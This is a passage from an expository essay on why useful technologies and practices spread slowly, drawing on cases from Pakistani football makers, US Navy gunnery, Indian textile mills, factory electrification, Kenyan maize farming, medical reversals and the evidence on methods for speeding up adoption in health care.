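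Chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. The result is weaker if adoption means buying a new die. Eight of the 13 firms accepted the offer, but only three of those bought a die, and one of the three hadn't yet used it. Chance could explain the difference in purchases between the groups (p = 0.21). The offer also came with a warning to owners that their workers had a reason to mislead them. The warning may have persuaded some owners, in which case the money mattered less than it seems. Either way, the problem was between owners and workers, because the die and its price were the same for both groups.

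The two bonuses together cost $270, which the median firm would save in less than three weeks. Owners could have paid them themselves. Some may not have thought of it, and Atkin and colleagues suggest that others were reluctant to change how they paid people, because workers might resent the change or doubt that the owner would stick to it. One cutter turned down the $150 because it was "not worth all the tensions in future". The large firm that bought 32 dies of its own did not have this problem because it already paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

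### Gunnery in the US Navy

People can also resist a method that costs them no money. As a ship rolls, its guns swing between the sky and the sea. Until 1898, a naval gunner set his gun at the angle for the estimated range, waited for the roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. According to the historian Elting Morison (1950), a British captain named Percy Scott noticed during practice in rough weather that one gunner was doing much better than the others. The man was unconsciously turning the wheel that raised and lowered the barrel to follow the target.

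Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do this easily. He also remounted the telescope sights, which had recoiled into gunners' eyes, and set up a small moving target for daily practice. His method was called continuous-aim firing. In 1899 five American ships using the old method each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away. Between them they hit it twice, both times in the sails. Six years later one gunner using the new method hit a target 15 times in a minute at the same range. Comparing a squadron with a single gunner, who may have been a very good one, exaggerates the improvement, but the improvement was clearly enormous.

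William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned continuous-aim firing from Scott in China in 1900, tried it on his own ship and sent 13 reports to Washington over two years. At first nobody replied, and cockroaches ate some of the filed reports. When Sims sent copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance answered that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie in the crews' training. It also said the method was impossible, because in its tests five men could not move a gun fast enough to make up for the roll of a ship.

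The bureau had done those tests on dry land. At sea the deck tilts under the gun, but the gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way, so the gunner has less work to do. By then Scott's ships and some American ones were already firing the way the bureau had ruled out. Officials later called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice.

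Morison gives several ordinary reasons for the resistance. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment that the men he wrote to had designed. The navy had also just beaten Spain with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. But Morison thinks the main reason was that the navy was a society as well as a fighting force, with its routines, ranks and loyalties built around its weapons. Officers sensed, correctly, that a change in gunnery would upset these. The new method led to changes in ship design and tactics, and the gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most important people on board.

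This is a persuasive reading of a single case, but the officers never gave it as their reason, and it's hard to tell whether they resisted because their way of life was threatened or because their pride was hurt. Sims wanted "scalps or nothing", and Morison concedes that his tone made it difficult for self-respecting men to give in. Only about four years passed between Scott's discovery and Roosevelt's decision, which is very fast compared with the other cases of resistance in military history, including Roanne. Roosevelt could overrule everybody else in the navy, and he happened to read what Sims sent him.

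Skilled workers can become attached to a method for similar reasons. Between 1864 and 1871, ten American companies began making steel by the new Bessemer process, and nine of them hired experienced British workmen. Those nine did better at first. The tenth, Cambria, trained Pennsylvania farm boys, and by the end of the 1870s it was well ahead. Morison argues that the process kept improving, and that the British workers resisted each change to what they knew while the farm boys had nothing to unlearn. Cambria may have had other advantages too, but the case suggests that experience can help a company adopt a new process and still slow its adoption of later improvements.

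### Missing management

At the cotton mills near Mumbai, the owners had both the power to change things and the most to gain, so conflicts like these can't explain the delay. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports an experiment on 17 of these firms, most of them family businesses with several hundred workers. Consultants spent a month assessing each firm's plants. At the plants in the treatment group, they then spent four more months helping managers introduce up to 38 practices.

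Most of these practices were simple. Managers started recording each fault in the cloth and each loom stoppage, and met daily to discuss the causes. They serviced machines to prevent breakdowns, kept the floors clear, labelled the yarn in the storeroom and recorded how much there was. Before that, in some plants, nobody had counted the piles of yarn, and workers mended faulty cloth by hand without asking what caused the faults.

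Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, because the mills made better cloth, worked more efficiently and held less stock. The researchers estimated that profit rose by more than $300,000 a year per plant, and within three years the treated firms had opened more new plants. The sample was small, so the 17% is a rough estimate. However, the control plants had also received the initial assessment, so advice alone is unlikely to have produced the change.

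Lack of information was the main reason the owners hadn't adopted these practices. They had never heard of some, and didn't think others, such as recording defects, would be profitable. An owner who believed his cloth was as good as his neighbours' saw no reason to count its faults, much as American manufacturers saw no need for control charts until they faced Japanese competition.

A mill could grow only as fast as its owner could find managers he trusted, and he usually trusted only his male relatives. A family with two sons could run perhaps two or three mills, however good its methods were. Badly managed firms could therefore survive for years without being driven out of business by better-run ones.

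For *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. When the researchers asked why practices had lapsed, two of the most common answers were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time.

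Judging by these answers, owners' lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. An owner who had seen a practice pay for itself could still lose it when the manager who ran it left. Someone has to check the records every day, so a shortage of managers can keep a firm from trying a practice, or make it drop one that everyone knows works. Still, keeping half of the practices for nine years is a good result compared with the Kenyan farmers, whose fertiliser use fell back within a few seasons.

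### The electric motor and the factory

A firm with willing workers and capable managers may still gain little from a new technology until it makes other changes to accommodate it. Economists call these changes complementary investment, which includes new skills, rules, buildings and ways of organising work. The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who asked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity took some forty years to make American factories much more productive. A general-purpose technology, which is useful across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, tends to need a lot of complementary investment.

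A factory in 1880 usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Every shaft and belt turned whenever anyone needed power. If the shafting took 30 horsepower to turn and each of 20 machines took 3, the engine had to supply 90 horsepower to run them all, and a third of it was wasted on turning the shafting. With only five machines running, the engine supplied 45 horsepower and two-thirds was wasted. Builders made factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them.

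Electrification then went through roughly three steps:

1. **One large motor replaced the steam engine.** Factories began doing this in the 1880s and 1890s. The shafts, belts and building stayed as they were, so the owner got cleaner power and perhaps a lower coal bill, but little else. Many factories later split the shafting into shorter sections, each with its own motor, which let them shut down one group of machines without stopping the rest.
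2. **Each machine got its own small motor.** This became common in the first decades of the 20th century. The five machines in the example would now take little more than 15 horsepower, and a broken belt no longer stopped a whole floor.
3. **Firms redesigned the factory.** Without shafts overhead, they could put up light, single-storey buildings, let in daylight through the roof and install cranes. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, and move them when the product changed.

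The biggest savings came from the third step, which was also the slowest because it usually meant a new building. An owner with a sound factory and a working steam engine had good reason to keep both until they wore out. Electricity from power stations was also expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it. The industries that electrified early were often growing and building new factories anyway.

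The historian Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives the share of power for driving factory machinery that came from electric motors.

| Year | Share from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1909 | About a quarter |
| 1919 | Just over half |
| 1929 | Nearly four-fifths |

A logistic curve through the first and last of these figures, with a ceiling of 100%, has a speed (b) of about 0.14, which means going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. New York's first power station opened in 1882, so motors took 17 years to reach 5% and another 20 to pass 50%.

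Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. This correlation doesn't prove the motors caused it, since industries that were modernising in other ways probably bought more motors too. But the timing fits his account well, because the gains came when firms had begun to rebuild their factories rather than when they first bought motors.

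### The productivity J-curve

A manager who measures results during the rebuilding will see productivity fall. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this can distort a whole country's statistics. Accountants and statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when staff spend a year working out new routines, they usually record only the wages, even though the routines may be worth as much to the firm as the machine.

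Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes $10 million worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of the workers stop making goods and reorganise the factory around a new technology. In each of those years, they create routines and skills worth $1 million. From the third year, all 100 workers make goods again, and the improvements add $500,000 a year to output.

| Year | Goods | Unrecorded investment | True output | Recorded output per worker |
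|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | $0 | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.5m | $0 | $10.5m | $105,000 |

Productivity actually rose by 5% without ever falling, but the recorded figures show it falling by 10% and then rising by nearly 17%. Part of the 5% is a return on the $2 million that the factory invested, but statisticians who never counted the investment will attribute that part to better technology. Plotted over time, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly like a letter J. The factory recovers its $2 million only at the end of year 6, and an owner who judged the project after two years would probably stop it.

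Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computers in the United States. They estimated that counting unrecorded investment connected with hardware and software would raise the level of productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9% over official figures. They inferred this investment from the stock market. When a firm's market value rose by much more than a dollar for each dollar it spent on computers, they assumed the difference reflected skills and routines the firm had built up. Share prices also rise when investors are too hopeful or when a firm gains market power, so the estimate could easily be too high.

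The argument is also risky, because the early part of a J-curve looks like failure. A firm that has wasted two years on a useless system will also have lower output and staff who say the benefits are coming. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the firm is changing how it works, as the factories of the 1920s visibly did.

### Rules from outside

Sometimes an organisation is ready to change but outsiders prevent it. A profession, for example, may have the legal right to decide who can do a job. In 1921, New Zealand began giving dental nurses about two years' training to fill and pull children's teeth in schools. In 1949, Massachusetts passed a law to try something similar, but repealed it the next year after dentists' associations objected. When therapists trained in New Zealand started work in Alaska Native villages in the 2000s, the American Dental Association went to court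 to stop them and failed. Minnesota became the first state to license dental therapists in 2009, 88 years after New Zealand started.

Dentists said they were protecting patients, who might suffer if a simple filling became complicated. They were also protecting their income, and it's difficult to say how much each motive counted. But Nash and colleagues (2012) reviewed research from many countries and concluded that therapists did the work within their training as well as dentists did. A foundation that supported dental therapy paid for the review, which is a reason for some caution, though by then New Zealand had used dental therapists for ninety years and would probably have noticed any serious harm.

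Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to withdraw a treatment that doctors already use. Bendectin, a pill for sickness in pregnancy, combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6. In the 1970s and early 1980s, parents sued its American maker, Merrell Dow, claiming that it had caused birth defects. Studies didn't support the claim, and the company won almost all of the cases that reached a final judgment, but defending them was expensive and it stopped making the drug in 1983. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated in 1999 that the drug had not been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. No company sold the combination in the United States again until 2013. Doctors could still tell patients to buy the two ingredients separately, but they had no approved product to point to when they did.

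Payment rules can delay the adoption of a method that everyone is allowed to use. Before 2020, Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for it, which removed most of the benefit of using video. The government lifted these limits in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, remote visits under Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Most of this increase was surely due to the pandemic, since patients and doctors wanted to avoid meeting in person. But Medicare kept paying after clinics reopened, and use stayed far above its old level, so the old rules had probably been suppressing some demand.

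Regulators can also delay adoption by asking for more proof. Propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it for irregular heartbeats in 1967, but for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) only in 1973, and for high blood pressure only in 1976. In the 1970s, the American pharmacologist William Wardell made such delays famous as the "drug lag". American doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for angina before 1973 because it was already on the market, but the company couldn't advertise it for that use. Britain's quicker approach also exposed patients to harm. In 1970 it approved practolol, a related drug that the FDA never approved, and some patients suffered serious damage to their eyes or abdomen before doctors worked out the cause.

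## When is it right to wait?

American regulators never approved practolol, so their slowness spared American patients the harm the drug did in Britain. Waiting can also be sensible for less dramatic reasons. A method that works well on average may do little for a particular person. It may soon get better or cheaper, and the evidence for it may turn out to be wrong.

### Farmers with little to gain

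In field trials across Kenya, hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields by 40 to 100%. Farmers had been able to buy both since the 1960s, but many still didn't plant hybrids, and the share who did hardly changed between 1997 and 2004. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) argues that most of the farmers who didn't plant hybrids had good reasons.

The farmers already knew the seed. In a survey of about 1,200 households, roughly 90% had planted hybrids at least once, and on average they had first done so 19 years earlier. About 30% switched to or from hybrids between the surveys of 1997, 2000 and 2004.

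A farmer profits from hybrids only if the extra maize is worth more than the seed, the fertiliser that usually goes with it, and the cost of getting both to the farm. Here are two farmers, with invented figures:

| | Near a shop | Far from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest without hybrids | 10 bags | 4 bags |
| Extra maize from hybrids | 6 bags (60%) | 6 bags (150%) |
| Cost of seed and fertiliser | 4 bags | 4 bags |
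| Cost of getting them to the farm | 1 bag | 3 bags |
| Profit from switching | 1 bag | −1 bag |

The second farmer would gain much more in percentage terms but is right not to switch. In a 2009 version of the study, Suri estimated that hybrids raised yields by 60% on average, before counting the cost of reaching a supplier. Farmers who switched back and forth gained almost nothing. Those who always planted hybrids gained a lot, but a small group who never planted them would have gained the most, about 150%. These farmers tended to live further from roads and fertiliser sellers. Seed was the same price all over Kenya, so a shop in a remote village couldn't charge more to cover its transport costs, and seed sellers had little reason to open one.

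The 150% estimate is the weakest of these, because the survey never recorded those farmers growing hybrids. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, tested the method on simulated farmers whose true gains were known. The method was accurate for farmers who switched, but could be badly wrong for those who always or never used the new technology. It assumes that a farmer's general skill doesn't affect the choice of seed. That may not hold if hybrids need more fertiliser, because skilled farmers have bigger harvests and can more easily afford it. Suri also showed that the farmers with the most to gain lived further from suppliers, but didn't show that the journey would have cost them more than they gained.

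The case for the farmers who switched is therefore stronger than the case for those who never planted hybrids. Even if the remote farmers were right to refuse, the country may still have been losing maize because of its pricing rule. *Filling a niche* (Bird, 2020) points to another supply problem, a shortage of varieties suited to African conditions. Farmers in the American South had also waited for hybrids suited to their region.

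### Horses and tractors

A method can also be a poor choice now and a good one later. American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and farmers bought tractors slowly until about 1940. Because a tractor cost roughly as much in the 1920s, after inflation, as it did in the 1940s and 1950s, many historians concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy them.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, disagree. They point out that the average tractor more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955, while its price rose only modestly. Farm wages also mattered, because horses take more labour. Suppose a team of horses costs $400 a year and needs 600 hours of work, while a tractor that does the same job costs $550 and needs 300 hours. At a wage of 40 cents an hour, the horses are cheaper ($640 against $670), but at 80 cents the tractor is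 cheaper ($790 against $880). Real farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

To see whether this could explain the delay, Manuelli and Seshadri modeled farmers who know everything about tractors, can rent one at any time and always choose the cheapest way to farm. Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely followed the real number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, the shortfall was much larger.

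The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model. They also cite an opposite finding by the historian Sally Clarke, who estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one and hadn't. Both could be partly right. The model shows that slow national adoption isn't proof of a mistake, but some farmers may still have chosen badly, which a national total wouldn't reveal.

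Early tractors also couldn't do every job on the farm. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) treats this limited scope as a separate source of delay. A farmer who still needed horses for some of the work would have had to pay for both the horses and a tractor.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be the better choice even when adopting a method now would probably be worthwhile. Suppose a hospital can spend $100,000, which it can't recover, on training and equipment for a new treatment. There is a 60% chance that the treatment works, in which case it brings benefits worth $20,000 in the first year and $180,000 after that. Otherwise it brings nothing. A large trial will show in a year whether it works.

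If the hospital adopts the treatment now, it can expect to gain 0.6 × $200,000 − $100,000 = $20,000. If it waits, it spends the money only if the trial succeeds, so it can expect to gain 0.6 × ($180,000 − $100,000) = $48,000. Waiting carries a 60% chance of losing $20,000 in benefits to the delay, but avoids a 40% chance of wasting $100,000.

Small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Situation | Expected gain from adopting now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
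|---|---|---|
| As described | $20,000 | $48,000 |
| Nobody is running a trial | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| The hospital can recover $90,000 if the treatment fails | $56,000 | $48,000 |
| The first-year benefit is $80,000 | $56,000 | $48,000 |

Waiting makes sense when adoption is hard to undo, useful evidence is on its way and little is lost in the meantime. But if every hospital leaves the others to produce that evidence, as farmers may leave their neighbours to try a new seed first, none of them learns anything by waiting.

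### Established treatments that failed

Medicine provides the strongest warning against adopting too early. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 medical reversals, in which a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or simpler one. The review covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

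In a review of 3,017 medical trials, 13% ended in the reversal of a practice. But only established practices can be reversed, and of the 1,644 trials that tested those, 24% ended in a reversal. Some of the reversed practices did harm. Among patients whose hearts had stopped, 3.1% left hospital with good brain function when ambulance crews used a chest-compression machine, compared with 7.5% when crews pressed by hand.

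A quarter may overstate how much of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The rate also depends on the field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found that 64 of 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals (13%) were reversals.

Some of the 396 practices may work after all. Reviews of all the available trials confirmed only 53% of the reversals, while the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. The list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties, but in the trial that put them there, women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. That difference could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as a third. Balas and Boren, and later Khan and colleagues, had counted mammography among the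 proven practices that doctors were slow to adopt.

The evidence on a common knee operation is firmer. The meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the knee, often tears as people age. In a partial meniscectomy, a surgeon trims the torn part through small cuts. By one estimate, American surgeons did this more than 465,000 times a year. The operation seemed sensible because the patient's knee hurt and a scan showed a tear. Many patients felt better afterwards, but people tend to have surgery when their pain is at its worst, and some would have improved without it.

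In 2013 an American trial compared partial meniscectomy with physical therapy in patients who had both a torn meniscus and osteoarthritis. After six months, the groups differed by only 2.4 points on a measure of physical function, which could easily be due to chance. These patients knew which treatment they had received. A Finnish trial avoided that problem by giving some patients sham surgery, in which the surgeon makes the cuts but leaves the meniscus alone. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* reports the latest results, published in April 2026. Of the 146 patients, 133 were still in the study after ten years, and those who had the real operation were no better off. According to SciTechDaily, the real-surgery group had more symptoms and was more likely to need further knee surgery. The trial is too small to measure such differences precisely,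 but a worthwhile benefit now looks very unlikely.

### Why doctors keep using them

Surgeons in Finland now do far fewer of these operations, but SciTechDaily reports that the operation is still widespread in many other countries. Giving up a practice, called de-adoption, is often as slow as adopting one. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Parsons Leigh, Niven and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of albumin, a blood protein that doctors add to fluids for very ill patients. Trials found that it didn't help most of these patients and harmed those with brain injuries, yet some patients with brain injuries still receive it. Parsons Leigh and colleagues write that new evidence alone has repeatedly failed to change practice, and that de-adoption is poorly understood.

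There are several likely reasons why doctors continue a practice after a trial contradicts it. A surgeon who stops performing an operation loses income and sees no benefit, because a patient who recovers without surgery looks much like one who recovers after it. A doctor who withholds a customary treatment may also get the blame if the patient does badly. And by the time of the trial, the practice may already be part of the rules.

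Intensive care doctors adopted tight blood sugar control on limited evidence. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single hospital found that keeping blood sugar within a low, narrow range reduced deaths. A second trial at the same hospital, in medical patients, found no reduction in deaths. Many professional bodies still recommended the method and doctors took it up fairly quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. *Quantity Over Quality* says that an American programme for improving surgery made tight control one of its measures of good care. Then in 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a trial that included both kinds of patient, found that tight control increased deaths. The American College of Physicians did not advise against it until two years later.

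Practice changes faster when a treatment is withdrawn from use. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a London hospital from 2005 to 2013. Doctors stopped using the drug activated protein C after a trial had unfavorable results and the manufacturer withdrew it, but they loosened their control of patients' blood sugar only gradually.

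There is less reason to wait for a second trial before giving up a treatment than before adopting one. Some doctors will want to wait because the first trial may be wrong, but a surgeon who stops doing an operation can start again next year, whereas a patient who has had the operation can't undo it.

### Prudence or inertia?

Good reasons to wait explain much of the delay described in earlier sections. They apply to the dry-land farmers in Nebraska who never planted hybrid corn, to Knox, who refused to take a risk on Blanc's muskets, and to the doctors who held off on using clot-dissolving drugs until the large trial of 1986.

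The case for waiting doesn't explain why Indian providers leave out oral rehydration salts (ORS). The treatment is cheap and proven, the child benefits at once, and a provider can go back to the old treatment with the next patient. The case for waiting also doesn't explain unwashed hands in delivery rooms. The football makers in Sialkot had a free die they could have tested on one sheet of material. Most of the seaweed farmers couldn't have been waiting for information about pod size, because they had never thought to ask about it.

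Fertiliser use in Kenya is harder to explain. Farmers with almost nothing to gain might well respond to free delivery, as Suri's account would predict, but distance can't explain why the same offer raised use more just after the harvest than some months later.

An observer can judge why people are waiting by what they do in the meantime, but not by how long they wait. Someone who is waiting for evidence should be able to say what would be enough, and should act when it arrives. Most doctors acted once the large trials of clot-dissolving drugs came out, but some reviewers did not. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance declared continuous-aim firing impossible when ships were already doing it.

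A careful profession should also adopt unproven methods more slowly than proven ones. But doctors took up tight blood sugar control after trials at one hospital, and they gave lidocaine for decades without good evidence that it saved lives. So general caution can't be why other doctors were slow to adopt better-tested treatments.

The best way to test a reason for waiting is to remove the obstacle it names and see whether people act. If remote Kenyan farmers could buy seed in their own village at the national price and still didn't plant it, distance would not be the main obstacle. Wagner and colleagues ran a similar test in India by giving providers free ORS, and found that lack of stock was not the main problem.

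A good outcome is weak evidence that waiting was prudent. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that none of 49 intensive care units had adopted tight blood sugar control before or after the NICE-SUGAR trial. Their patients avoided a harmful treatment, but if the 2001 finding that it saved lives had held up, more patients would have died because of the same delay. Nine of the units took part in NICE-SUGAR, so they were clearly trying to find out whether the treatment worked. The other 40 may have been waiting for the answer or just carrying on as usual.

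## What has made adoption faster?

When people are slow to adopt a practice out of habit or error, rather than for a good reason, governments and managers can try to speed them up. Researchers in a field called implementation science test ways of getting people to use practices that already have good evidence behind them, mostly in health care.

Researchers testing ways to speed up adoption often randomise whole clinics, because a doctor who learns a new routine for one patient will probably use it for the next. This makes trials expensive, since patients at the same clinic tend to get similar care and each extra patient there adds less information than one from somewhere else. If a trial has 40 patients at each of 50 clinics, and 5% of the variation in care is between clinics, its 2,000 patients provide only as much information as about 680 independent ones (2,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.05)). A seemingly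 large trial can therefore miss an improvement of a few percentage points, which is about what most methods achieve.

### Feedback, reminders and defaults

The most tested method is audit and feedback, which means showing professionals figures on their own practice. People are poor judges of their own performance, so they can learn something new from the figures. But *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* points out that people act on them only if they are motivated and able to change.

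The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review of medical evidence, covers 292 randomised studies. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, so doctors who had followed a recommendation for 60% of their patients would typically follow it for about 63%. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed a gain of more than 8.6 points. The average, which gives more weight to larger studies, was 6.2 points.

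The median has fallen with each version for which figures are at hand. It was 7 points in 2003, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, and 4.3 in 2012. Perhaps professionals now have less room to improve, since feedback has a larger effect where performance starts low. The reviewers also changed which studies they included and how they analysed them, so the decline may not be real.

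A hypothetical example shows why feedback usually has a small effect. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients don't get a recommended drug. Of those 40, 15 refuse it or can't take it, 15 have a doctor who doubts the evidence or a pharmacy that has run out, and 10 have a doctor who overlooks it. Feedback mainly helps those last 10. If 3 of them then get the drug, the share of patients receiving it rises from 60% to 63%.

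According to Cochrane, feedback seems to work better when it covers a person's own patients, compares that person with the best performers and includes a specific plan. Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues made no clear difference, perhaps because it shows many of them that they are already doing fine. Most of these findings come from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Oddly, repeated feedback was linked to smaller gains.

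Computer reminders deal with forgetting more directly, because they appear while the doctor is making the decision. Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials of them and found an average improvement of 5.8 percentage points, about the same as the average for feedback. But in the trials that measured results for patients, such as whether their blood pressure was under control, the median gain was only 0.3 points. Doctors also learn to click past reminders. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

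A default can have a much larger effect because the doctor has to act to avoid it. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) studied an American health system that changed its prescribing software to order the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98%. This was a before-and-after comparison, but few background trends produce a 23-point jump. Still, most doctors probably had no strong preference for the brand. Defaults also require a choice made in software and an option that suits nearly everyone, so they can't be used for practices such as hand washing. Doctors will also follow a wrong default as readily as a right one.

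### Peers, payments and rules

A respected colleague can answer objections that a reminder can't, and show that the new practice works on the same ward with the same equipment. Flodgren and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 trials in which researchers recruited such people to promote a practice, and found a median improvement of 10.8 points. That is four times the median for feedback, but many of the trials combined persuasion with other methods, as the Keystone programme in Michigan did. Researchers also have to find out whom the staff respect, who may differ from subject to subject.

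Paying doctors and hospitals for better care has a more disappointing record. From 2004 the British government paid family doctors for meeting targets in the care of chronic diseases. Campbell and colleagues (2009) found that care had already been improving. After the payments began, it improved faster for asthma and diabetes at first, then levelled off. In the United States, Jha and colleagues (2012) compared 252 hospitals in a bonus scheme with 3,363 others. After six years, 11.8% of patients in the scheme's hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 11.7% in the others. The bonuses went to the hospitals rather than to the doctors and nurses who had to do the work, whereas the bonus in Sialkot went to the cutter who stood to lose from the new die.

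Rules work best when it is easy to check whether people obey. In 2005 Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, made flu vaccination a condition of employment. Rakita and colleagues (2010) report that 97.6% of staff were vaccinated in the first year and more than 98% in each of the next four, and that fewer than 0.2% left their jobs because of the requirement. Sepsis treatment is harder to supervise. New York State required hospitals to adopt protocols for it in 2013, and Kahn and colleagues (2019) estimate that the death rate was later 3.2 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in four other states. That is a large benefit, but a rule can also produce little more than paperwork, as in Ontario, where deaths barely changed after surgical checklists became mandatory.

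### After the programme ends

The British payments also let researchers see what happens when an incentive stops. In 2014 the government dropped some of the targets, and Minchin and colleagues (2018) followed 12 of them. Within a year, the share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points. The equivalent figure for thyroid tests, whose results go from the laboratory to the record automatically, fell by 12. Doctors probably kept giving much of the advice but stopped recording it. If so, some of the original improvement also came from better record-keeping.

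Researchers know less about how to keep a practice going than about how to start one. In *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies*, Hailemariam, Bustos and colleagues (2019) found 26 studies on sustaining public health programmes, but only six described deliberate steps to make a programme last. Funding mattered most consistently, and every study from a low-income country reported a lack of it as an obstacle. Programmes also lasted better when staff could adapt them to local conditions.

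But a programme that staff keep adapting may lose most of what made it work. Most of the 26 studies counted a programme as sustained if it was still running, and only four measured whether people had kept up the new behaviour and were still benefiting. By the first standard, a clinic that kept the programme's name, forms and coordinator could count as sustaining it even if it did little for patients.

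Evidence from other fields suggests that a practice lasts if someone continues to need it. American factories, for example, gave up statistical quality control when they lost the wartime customer who demanded it.

### Dexamethasone for COVID-19

All of these methods involve actively promoting a practice, but in June 2020 British hospitals adopted dexamethasone for severe COVID-19 with very little promotion. Doctors had long used this cheap steroid against inflammation. They had been uncertain whether it would help COVID-19 patients, because steroids also weaken the body's defences against infection.

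Researchers at Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial in March 2020 to test several treatments at once. By June they had enrolled more than 11,500 patients at over 175 hospitals. According to the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), 2,104 patients received dexamethasone and 4,321 received usual care. Under usual care, 41% of patients on ventilators and 25% of those on oxygen alone died within 28 days. Dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those on oxygen alone. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, and may have done slightly worse.

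The researchers announced this on 16 June, and the chief medical officer sent hospitals an alert the same day. The version in *CMO Messaging*, from the British drug regulator, the MHRA, covered in a few sentences which patients should be considered for the drug and how plentiful it was. The government had been stockpiling dexamethasone since March and had 200,000 courses, according to AFP's *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020). At the £5 a course reported in HuffPost UK's *Lifesaving Coronavirus Drug Approved For Immediate Use By NHS*, that stock cost about £1 million, so the government would have lost little if the trial had failed.

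Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked steroid use in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of COVID-19 patients on oxygen received a steroid, some of them for other illnesses. In the researchers' model, use jumped from 29% to 49% immediately after the announcement. It levelled off in October and was 75 to 80% in January 2021. By Balas and Boren's standard of use in 50% of eligible patients, the lag was a few months at most.

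Some of the same researchers had been much more critical at the time. In *Delayed adoption of corticosteroids as standard of care for hypoxic patients*, Närhi, Drake and colleagues (2020) called the uptake "slow and incomplete" because a quarter of patients on oxygen admitted in August and September had received no steroid. They estimated that treating everyone on oxygen since June would have prevented 55 deaths in the hospitals they studied. Two years later, some of them compared the same change with the usual 17 years and called it rapid. Both judgments are fair, but only the first helps a hospital find patients who should be getting the steroid and aren't.

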